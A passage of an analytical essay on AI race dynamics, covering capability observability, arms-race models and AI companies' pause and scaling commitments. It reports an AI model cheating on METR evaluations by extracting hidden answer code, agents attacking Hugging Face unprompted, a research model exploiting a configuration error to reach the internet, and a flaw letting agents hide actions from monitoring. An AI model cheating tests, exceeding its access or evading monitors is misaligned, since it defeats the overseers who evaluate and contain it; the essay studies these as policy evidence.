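Meserole pointed out in 2018 that markets are a useful source of information about AI, since rivals can study what a company sells. This works poorly for cyber capability in 2026. Anyone who tests Fable 5.1 on risky tasks will mostly be testing Opus 4.8, so rivals can learn little from the market about Fable 5.1's cyber capability, the ability that worries them most.

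A better signal is what a developer does with the software flaws its model finds. If it reports them, the software's makers can fix them for users everywhere, including in China. Anyone planning an attack would give something up by reporting a flaw, because they could no longer rely on it once everyone had fixed it. OpenAI said it was reporting two previously unknown flaws that Astra had found and used during a test. Such reports are the kind of costly signal that Kydd has in mind, but a rival cannot tell how many other flaws the company or its government has kept secret.

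Letting Chinese defenders use the restricted version would answer the complaint about access, but it would also give China the capability that the United States fears, because a defensive tool needs little change to be used for attack. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states may do better to set rules about behaviour than about possession. A rule against attacking power grids, for example, doesn't require knowing anything about anyone's model weights. However, a state learns of a violation only after the damage is done, and may be unable to prove who was responsible.

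### AI that does AI research

A system that automates AI research may have no military function. It writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results, and customers pay for the same skills in ordinary software work. But a rival who believes in an intelligence explosion will be alarmed by what the system might produce, and will see its use inside an AI company as a step towards a decisive lead.

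METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined Mythos 5.1 before its release and concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model did best where success was easy to measure and fell short of experts where the work called for judgement. METR still expected it to speed up researchers noticeably. Anthropic, which published these findings, also judged that the model made a real difference to research but did not accelerate it dramatically.

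Such assessments can reassure a rival who trusts the assessor, but they describe one model at one time. They don't show how much of a company's computing power goes to its own research, or whether it has a better system it has not released. To learn that, an inspector would need to see the experiments themselves. Disclosure would harm the company more here than in the other three cases, because a record of how it improves its models is close to a set of instructions for catching up with it. An AI company that admitted inspectors would be risking its next several products, rather than the recipe for a single medicine that a drug company risks.

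### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general belongs in the dead zone, but argue that a project to build superintelligence does not. Such a project would stand out from most civilian work because it would need chips that outsiders can identify as meant for AI and the very largest data centres. Superintelligence also cannot be part of the economy or the armed forces yet, because nobody has built it. Inspectors could check the project without seeing much else, especially if its owner trained models at separate sites from those that run military AI. By this reasoning, superintelligence belongs in the same category as long-range missiles.

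A very large training site does narrow the list of suspects, because a hospital's image-reading software or a bank's fraud detector needs far less computing power than a frontier model. But those left on the list are mostly companies with products to sell. OpenAI's most capable broadly deployed model is also the first it has classed as Critical in cyber capability, and some of its larger training runs in the summer of 2026 were for later versions of the same model. An outsider cannot tell from the scale of such a run whether the developer wants a better assistant, a superintelligence or both.

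The claim about integration has a similar weakness. The likely predecessors of superintelligence are already part of the economy, even though superintelligence itself is not. Frontier developers improve their models in steps and sell many of them, using the same staff, chips and methods for each. An inspector looking for a superintelligence project would find a working business and learn how it makes its products.

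A secret government project would fit Katzke and Futerman's description better. A vast data centre with no customers and no published models would be hard to pass off as a business. But a government that understood this would have a reason to put its project inside a company that sold products, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat. A rival would then suspect every large developer, including those with no such project.

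One version of Katzke and Futerman's argument withstands these objections. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited ships by size, whatever their intended use. An agreement that capped the size of training runs would likewise not need to distinguish superintelligence projects from products, but it would rule out any commercial product that needed a larger run. Katzke and Futerman think states would give up a lot to avoid a race, and if they are right about the danger, losing those products may be worth it. They also concede that a cap would be harder to enforce if developers could spread training over many sites, or if better methods let them train a superintelligence with much less computing power.

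Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart, as they did when missiles went into silos and space rockets did not. AI developers could make the purpose of their work easier to identify by training models at one set of sites, serving customers from another and keeping military work away from both. Militaries had a separate reason to use silos, which protected missiles from attack. AI companies have a financial reason not to separate their sites, because a data centre that can switch between training and serving customers earns more than one limited to either task.

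## What rivals can and cannot observe about AI capabilities

Even if AI developers kept commercial and military work at separate sites, outsiders would not know how capable the systems inside were. Outsiders can see or estimate the inputs (buildings, electricity and chips) and test released models, but unreleased models, new training methods, and abilities that nobody has yet drawn out of a model stay hidden.

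### Buildings, power and chips

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite pictures, building permits and company statements. AI chips give off so much heat that most large sites need rows of fans or cooling towers outdoors. According to its *Methodology*, researchers count these machines, calculate how much heat they can remove, and use the result to estimate how much electricity the computers use. They then estimate the number of chips from that figure and what they know of the owner's purchases.

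Epoch AI thinks that 80 per cent of its estimates of a site's computing load are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Its *AI data centers* reports that the most power the computers at any single site can draw has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. An error of 1.4 times therefore equals about five months of growth. Some errors have been larger. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it mistook one kind of cooler for another.

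The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia. Observers saw blurred colours over the fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside, and judged from these signs that buildings there had started operating. By August 2026, Epoch estimated that the site had the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The estimate assumes that the buildings are about 76 per cent full, the reported figure for the surrounding area. If they were full, the total would be nearer 107,000.

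Observing one site reveals little about a country's total computing capacity. Epoch's database covers an estimated 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the share could be anywhere from 30 to 78 per cent. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, so the gap is more serious for estimates of China's total. Sales figures are only a partial check. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) notes that Epoch's count of chips sold is based on financial reports and analysts' estimates.

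Even a perfect count of chips would not show who is using them. Developers rent much of their computing power from other companies, and Epoch often cannot determine which developer uses a site or how much of it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its chips without something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers.

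Rivals can see a large site being built well before it starts operating. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building started operating around June 2025, 20 months later. A government that watches closely should rarely be surprised by a large new site, though it may be surprised by what runs there.

### Released models

A rival can run a model with published weights on its own computers, remove the safeguards and study the model indefinitely. If the developer only sells access, its filters can hide the abilities that most worry a foreign government, as Fable 5.1's filters do.

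Observers often compare developers by how long a freely downloadable model takes to match a closed model's scores. This measures the gap between releases, which may differ from the gap between the developers. Suppose an open model released in June matches a closed model released the previous December. The lag looks like six months, but if the closed model's developer had already been using it internally for four months, and the open model was released as soon as it was finished, the real lag was ten months. A rival that knew only the release dates would underestimate how far behind it was.

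Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, writes in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues that companies used to hold some finished models back for many months. By 2025 they were typically giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks. Brundage takes this as a sign that competition leads companies to cut corners. The shorter delay also made the models on sale a better guide to what developers possessed. Restricted releases such as the Mythos models have since had the opposite effect, because a model can be in use for months while most rivals have no access to it.

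### What stays hidden

If a developer finds a way to train equally good models with a quarter of the computing power, its chips can do the work of four times as many, but satellite images will show no change. The improvement may be just a few pages of instructions, which are easy to keep secret but also easy to steal.

A developer can publish an unreleased model's results, such as a proof or a software flaw it found. If others can check a result, they know the system can do at least that much. They still don't know how many attempts failed, how much the work cost or how much people helped. The developer also chooses which results to publish, so a modest announcement may mean that the model is weak or that the developer is cautious about what it discloses.

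Developers may not know the limits of their own models either. A test score depends on the wording of the instructions and on the harness, the software that lets a model run programs, see the results and try again. Testers who use a poor harness will underestimate what the model can do. A rival that steals the weights and builds a better harness could get more from the model than its developer did.

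Testers can be unsure of a model's capabilities even with good access, as an evaluation in June 2026 shows. METR (2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, which supplied the final model, a version without guardrails and a view of the model's raw reasoning. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time, but the model kept cheating. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it used its trial submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained.

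| How METR scores attempts at cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the range in the middle row extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

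The right row to use depends partly on the reader's purpose. A company that wants honest software work should count cheating on the test as a failure, but a government worried about cyberattacks might count it as a success, because breaking into the test takes skills close to those used in an attack.

METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond others of its time, based on the long-run trend and on further test scores that OpenAI had shared. A foreign government would have to take those scores on trust. It would also notice that OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

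### Planning for the top of the range

A cautious government that cannot narrow such a range will probably plan for the upper end. If both sides do this, Richardson's model gives a much larger build-up. Suppose each side wants one unit for its own reasons, plus 0.6 of a unit for every unit it thinks its rival has. If both know the other's real stock, they stop at 2.5 units each. If each assumes the rival has 1.4 times its real stock, they stop at 6.25. If each assumes twice the real stock, they never stop, because every unit one side adds leads the other to add 1.2.

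Each side in this example has only allowed for error, which is ordinary prudence. Neither has become more hostile or more afraid of losing. In practice, limited budgets would end the buildup and the two sides would learn something along the way, but they would already have paid for weapons to match what they estimated the other might have, rather than what it actually had.

Hidden capability also makes bluffing possible. A weak state may want to look strong to deter attack, and a state that is catching up may want to look weak until it has finished. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reviews earlier models in which states keep their strength private to bargain better, even though this makes war more likely. Rivals know that states can benefit from both kinds of deception, so they discount what they hear, and even an honest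 statement that a model is unremarkable does little to reassure them.

Rendall and colleagues also describe a danger specific to cyber weapons. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its systems. Each side could then believe, with evidence, that it would win.

### A German bomb and a missile gap

The Manhattan Project began as a precaution against a German atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and in 1939 Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger. Nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to build, and according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, estimates in 1939 and 1940 of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1944 the project was taking 0.4 per cent of American GDP.

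The German atomic bomb effort was small. Its leaders decided in 1942 not to build a bomb on an industrial scale, and German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. American investigators worked this out from captured papers in late 1944. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail.

The overestimate does not show that starting the project was a mistake. A German monopoly would have been catastrophic, and in 1942 nobody in Washington could rule it out. But the overestimate cannot explain why the work continued after the investigators had corrected it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learnt that there was no German bomb to deter, but almost all his colleagues stayed. By then the project had other purposes, including the war against Japan.

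In the late 1950s the United States feared a "missile gap". The American air force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The air force also stood to gain from high estimates, since it would operate many of the missiles built in response.

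By 1961, when the Americans learnt the truth, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Khrushchev later acknowledged that he had been bluffing. American production continued despite this lead, and by 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000. The false estimate helped to start the build-up, but something else must have kept it going. Better intelligence might therefore have delayed the American programme or made it smaller, but there is little reason to think it would have prevented one. Khrushchev's bluff made him look strong for a few years but left him facing a much better-armed enemy.

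Governments also underestimate rivals. The United States knew that the Soviet Union was working on a satellite, but President Eisenhower was in no hurry to be first, and the American project, Vanguard, fell behind schedule. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Vanguard's first attempt failed in December, and the United States launched its first satellite, on an army rocket, in January 1958, only four months after Sputnik.

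Khrushchev later boasted about missiles he did not have, and Sputnik made the bluff more credible because the rocket that launched it was a version of a real Soviet long-range missile. Sputnik had also surprised American officials, which gave them good reason to distrust low estimates of Soviet capabilities. An AI developer could similarly surprise its rivals with one unexpected release, and they might then believe exaggerated claims about what came next.

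A secret build-up can end without shocking rivals. South Africa assembled a nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990, then dismantled them. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that hiding the programme avoided a race, because South Africa's rivals did not know how far behind they were. The case is limited evidence that secrecy prevents races, since few of South Africa's neighbours could have built a bomb anyway.

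### Striking before the evidence is in

A rival that fears a sudden shift in power can build more, or it can attack before the shift happens. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models one state that may invest in a powerful weapon and another that may start a preventive war to stop it. The investment is expensive and takes effect only after a delay.

If a state's rival can see its investment in a new weapon perfectly, there is no war, however large the resulting shift in power would be. The state knows its rival would attack before the weapon was finished, so it never starts building. If the investment might go unnoticed, the state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapon only once it is finished. The rival knows this and may attack without proof that the weapon exists or is being built.

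Suppose a preventive war would do a government 5 units of harm and would certainly work, while a rival's secret weapon would do it 100. War is worthwhile once the government thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the rival is building the weapon. At that threshold, 95 out of 100 such wars would hit a state that was building nothing. If the war did 50 units of harm, the government would need to be at least 50 per cent sure. Debs and Monteiro similarly find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to fall on states that are not arming. An effective means of stopping secret programmes also deters most states from starting them, so a larger share of the suspects are innocent.

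Debs and Monteiro apply the model to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 but could not prove that it had no nuclear programme. Saddam Hussein may have preferred some doubt, because it helped him against Iran, Israel and enemies at home. American leaders expected an easy victory and thought an Iraqi bomb would be a disaster, so weak evidence was enough for them to invade. The United States did not attack North Korea, which had an actual weapons programme but could have responded with a devastating conventional bombardment.

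David Lake disputes this interpretation, blaming self-delusion in both governments and saying that Washington ignored signs that the programme had ended. William Spaniel objects that imperfect information cannot explain the war, since Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting began. Debs and Monteiro admit that their model takes as given how much a government fears the weapon. That fear explains much of the decision to go to war in 2003. The comparison with North Korea is more persuasive than the account of Iraq alone, because suspicion was high in both cases and the expected toll of a war still made a difference.

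For the United States and China, a preventive war could mean nuclear retaliation, so each should need to be very certain that the other's project is a threat before starting one. Cheap, deniable sabotage of a data centre would require much less certainty, so it would be more likely to hit a project that posed no threat. Rivals also have less to observe than in the nuclear cases. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which the estimated date of completion predicts preventive war better than whether a state is arming, but nobody agrees on what would count as completion for AI.

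### Does knowing more make a race safer?

In the first formal model of an AI race, openness did not solve the problems caused by hidden capability. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the first version of their 2016 model of skimping on safety. They compared what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

The table below shows the chances of disaster that their formulas give for two teams. When enmity is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. "Skill range" is the largest possible difference in capability between teams, relative to what a team would gain by dropping every precaution. When the range is large, skill matters more than recklessness.

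| Enmity | Skill range | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's cannot tell whether cutting corners would win the race or only spoil a win it would have had anyway. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but it wins only if its rival is weak too, which becomes rare as the range of capabilities widens. When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because the leader cuts corners to stay ahead. Close races also become rarer as the range widens, but more slowly.

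Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger increases as teams know more about capabilities, but their results do not always support this. When enmity is moderate and skill matters little, making both teams' capabilities public reduces the risk from 56 to 42 per cent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues make one change to the original model, in which the team with the highest score always wins. They add luck, so that a side wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*m* × lead)), where *m* is a number they call decisiveness. If one of two equal states keeps every precaution and the other drops them all, the reckless one wins 73 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and 99.8 per cent when *m* is 6.

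The later paper also finds that complete ignorance is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own capability. It differs from the earlier paper on public information, which it finds riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive, enmity is high and the range of skill is wide enough. In its plotted example, public information is safer below *m* = 6 and riskier above it. When luck matters more, states that can see they are level gain less by cutting corners and quickly become more careful, while states that cannot see each other adjust more slowly. Public information also lets a state discover that it is far behind and stop trying.

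Whether openness helps or harms depends on how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging this by how confidently people predict progress. Physicists in several countries were still publishing work on fission around 1940, when nobody was sure a bomb was possible, and the Americans became secretive as success looked more likely. If AI developers can count on more computing power to produce better models, small advantages may matter a great deal, in which case openness does harm. If the next large advance depends on an idea nobody has had yet, luck matters more and openness helps.

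Both papers treat information as either correct or absent, but the Americans who feared a German bomb or a missile gap held false beliefs. A state that wrongly thinks its rival is just behind will cut corners as readily as one that knows it. The papers' models are therefore of little use for judging the value of correcting an error, which is what better observation would have done in both historical cases. Complete ignorance is not a possible policy anyway, since a developer can hardly avoid learning something about its own AI systems.

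### Would a faster race end the ambiguity?

In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps says she thinks the most dangerous time is the long approach to AGI, when states know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, with its crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that getting through this period quickly could be safer than lingering in it. She also hopes that AGI, once built, would help governments foresee how a rival might interpret a blockade or sanctions.

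The argument holds only if the danger per year stays roughly constant as development speeds up. If ambiguity creates a 1 per cent chance of war each year, the chance of war is about 18 per cent over 20 years and 10 per cent over ten. If doubling the pace also doubled the yearly danger, the chance over ten years would again be about 18 per cent. These figures leave out accidents, which Brundage expects to become more likely as companies hurry.

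Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long ambiguous period to shorten. Brundage, in the same volume, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, little of that period is left to shorten. It is also unclear whether the arrival of AGI would end it. Rivals would still want to know whose system was better and how fast it was improving, and a faster pace would give them less time to find out.

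Kreps's case for speed assumes enough openness for governments to follow one another's progress through published tests, the computing power developers use and what they disclose about their models. Much of the benefit she describes would come from that openness, which states could have without racing. The collection's editors ask whether competition would make openness less likely, and the history of the atomic bomb suggests that it would.

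Her case for openness conflicts with the race models less than it first appears to, because it is about preventing war and they are about accidents. In Debs and Monteiro's model, seeing what a rival is building prevents an attack, while in the race models, seeing that a rival is nearly level can lead both sides to neglect safety. A government could in principle reveal what it is building without revealing how advanced it is, for example by showing that it has no secret military project while keeping its test scores private. This is hard with AI because the computing power that would expose a secret project is also one of the best clues to who is ahead.

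Kreps also notes that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma. A state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may lose an advantage and get nothing in return. She expects states to open up in small steps that others can check, so that no state has to risk much at once.

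## Whether AI companies face a security dilemma among themselves

AI companies' motives are easier to determine than those of states, because some companies have publicly explained why they build systems they consider dangerous. Their explanation resembles a security dilemma. A careful company fears that a careless rival will take the lead, so it stays at the frontier as a precaution. The rival sees it only as a competitor and speeds up its own development.

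### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic has published the fullest version of this argument. It starts from the claim that powerful AI will arrive whatever any one company does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that deciding not to build it deprives people of its benefits or "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

The next premise is that the danger depends on who builds the technology and how. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks developers can change the odds of disaster through how they train a model, the safeguards they add and their willingness to hold it back. If he is right, it matters a great deal whether the leading company is careful.

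Anthropic sets out its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It says there that if a careful company stopped development, developers "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for, so the policy is partly a hedge against it.

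Amodei also expects a careful leading company to improve its rivals' behavior, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have told them. Rival armies do not influence each other this way because they do not usually compete for the same recruits.

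Building capability as insurance creates a security dilemma if it makes rivals speed up, and Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks this is a bad trade, because Anthropic leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and even Anthropic's practices are far from good enough.

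One difficulty is that every developer can make this argument about every other. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk. OpenAI has promised that its safeguards will stay more protective than those of a careless rival. Either company could see the other as the careless one, and if both were wrong, they would be racing unnecessarily.

Amodei also weakens the case for being first by saying in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. The case for leading then depends on how much influence a company would lose in second place compared with how much more slowly the whole field would move, neither of which is easy to measure.

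He also has reasons to build that do not depend on what others do. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first, but also because he believes that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. A company that would stop if everyone stopped is in a trust dilemma, but if it would carry on even then, fear of rivals does not explain why it builds.

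In June 2026, Anthropic backed a pause on the condition that well-resourced developers in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). Quartz describes the proposal as a way for developers and governments to slow down or pause temporarily. The proposal leaves open what Anthropic would want if a permanent halt were possible.

### Governments, customers and survival

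American developers operate under a government that can enforce rules, as its June order against two of Anthropic's models showed. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the government cited undefined national security concerns in the order. A government that can impose such an order could also punish a company for breaking a promise to slow down.

Unlike states, AI companies are subject to governments that could hold them to promises they make to each other. So far, however, the law may be an obstacle to such promises. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and companies that agreed to slow AI development might be punished under it. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants an American antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate.

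Competing for customers also gives companies a reason to race that has nothing to do with safety. Amodei blames commercial incentives for the race to the bottom, and Quartz reports that in a January 2026 essay he called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap".

Competition for customers can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 10 and racing alone is worth 2. If a company that races alone also takes sales worth *s* from a rival that holds back, each company should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above (1 + *s*)/9. When *s* is above 8, no chance is high enough, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

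| Sales that move to a company racing alone (*s*) | Required confidence that the rival will hold back | Type of game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | Trust dilemma |
| 4 | 56% | Trust dilemma |
| 7 | 89% | Trust dilemma |
| 9 | No level is enough | Prisoner's dilemma |

Inspections could solve the problem when *s* is 4, and perhaps when it is 7. When *s* is 9, each company would race even if it were certain that the other was holding back. A government could then help by penalising companies that race. A penalty of 5 would lower the confidence each company needs in the other's restraint to 56 per cent, and a penalty above 10 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. The largest difference between companies and states is that nobody can fine the United States or China for racing.

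Losing also harms a company less than conquest harms a state. Its investors may lose their money, but its staff can find other jobs, and a company in second place can recover. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so it can probably withstand falling behind for a while. A milder defeat should make restraint easier, as in the earlier models of accident risk.

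Despite these differences, a careless developer endangers everyone, including its competitors. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, when the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A company cannot protect itself from such accidents by winning more customers. If it hurries to build stronger AI for its own defence, it may create the same danger for others.

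That is a real security dilemma, but it differs from the one between states that Jervis described. A state wants to know whether its rival means to attack. An AI company mainly has to worry about its rival's mistakes, so proof of good safeguards would reassure it much more than proof of good intentions. The fear of losing customers, recruits or a high share price comes from ordinary commercial competition. It can cause just as much haste, but reassurance about safety will not reduce it.

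### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's original safety rules did not depend on what its rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described them as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

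Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026 and instead included an appendix of commitments related to competitors in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). In version 3.4, which took effect in July, the company explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem". It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so a pause by one could leave the world less safe if the others continued. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

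The appendix in version 3.4 covers three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
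| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| It has strong evidence that a rival uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's specific promises do not cover the case its argument is about, in which a careless rival is close behind. In that case, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. In April it added that it might pause even where none of the specific promises applied.

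A promise to be careful if others are careful suits a trust dilemma, but it is weak because it requires evidence that the others are being careful. If Anthropic had five rivals at the frontier, all of them careful, and an independent 80 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have enough evidence to trigger its promise only 33 per cent of the time. A single secretive company could release Anthropic from the promise without doing anything dangerous.

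The threshold is also high. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress in a way that looks likely to accelerate it further. WPXI reports that METR, after reviewing internal data in autumn 2026, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. The two promises to delay may still not have applied to anything Anthropic had built, though this estimate sounds close to the threshold. The policy measures capabilities in general, and compares their rate of improvement with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research.

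The policy also lets Anthropic argue that its models add little to a danger that other companies' models already create. If Anthropic relies on this argument when the overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its rivals. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve. These checks are useful, but the reasoning is flawed when several companies use it at once. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 per cent if one company races, 12 per cent if two do and 13 per cent if three do. Each of three racing companies can truthfully say that stopping alone would remove only one percentage point of risk, even though the risk would fall by 13 points if all three stopped.

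In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI call version 3.0 the most significant update so far to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider developers' safety promises worthless. He asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

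Anthropic's reasoning is sound if its rivals would carry on, but it could have made the pledge conditional from the start. It dropped an unconditional pledge before the situation it feared had arisen, which gave rivals a reason to doubt its later promises. In a trust dilemma, such doubt makes restraint less likely.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI also takes rivals' conduct into account in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its own safeguards at a more protective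 level.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, and The Decoder noted that the update followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. In 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's condition is better than Anthropic's in one respect, because a release is easier to see than a rival's private plans. The clause also cannot start a race by itself, since another company has to lower its standards first. But it can allow the least careful developer to drag down the standards of companies that had meant to do better. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. OpenAI could then go as low as 4, if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. A third company with the same rule could then lower its safeguards too.

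The condition about overall risk should prevent most of this. But it can fail in the same way as Anthropic's argument about small additions, because each company's adjustment may look harmless once another has already made the world more dangerous.

### Stopping after an accident

In 2026 several developers slowed or stopped parts of their work, which gave outsiders a rare chance to see whether rivals respond when a competitor changes its plans.

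OpenAI was the first to pause. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability. Anthropic wrote in a post at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

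OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and its engineers closed the escape routes the agents found. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

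The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

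These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic view, that no company dares to stop unless the others do. OpenAI stopped twice without any promise from a rival. But it stopped after its models had got out of control, when continuing might also have brought lawsuits and new regulation. The September pause also lasted only eleven days, about an eighth of a three-month lead. A company may accept a delay of that length after an accident and still refuse to give up months of progress to prevent a danger that has not yet appeared.

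### Amodei's call and the replies

Employees of AI companies also called for a slower pace in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei linked to in his September essay. He proposed that each company give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for others to do the same.

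Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to match that commitment. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk of xAI replied, "Dario is right", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

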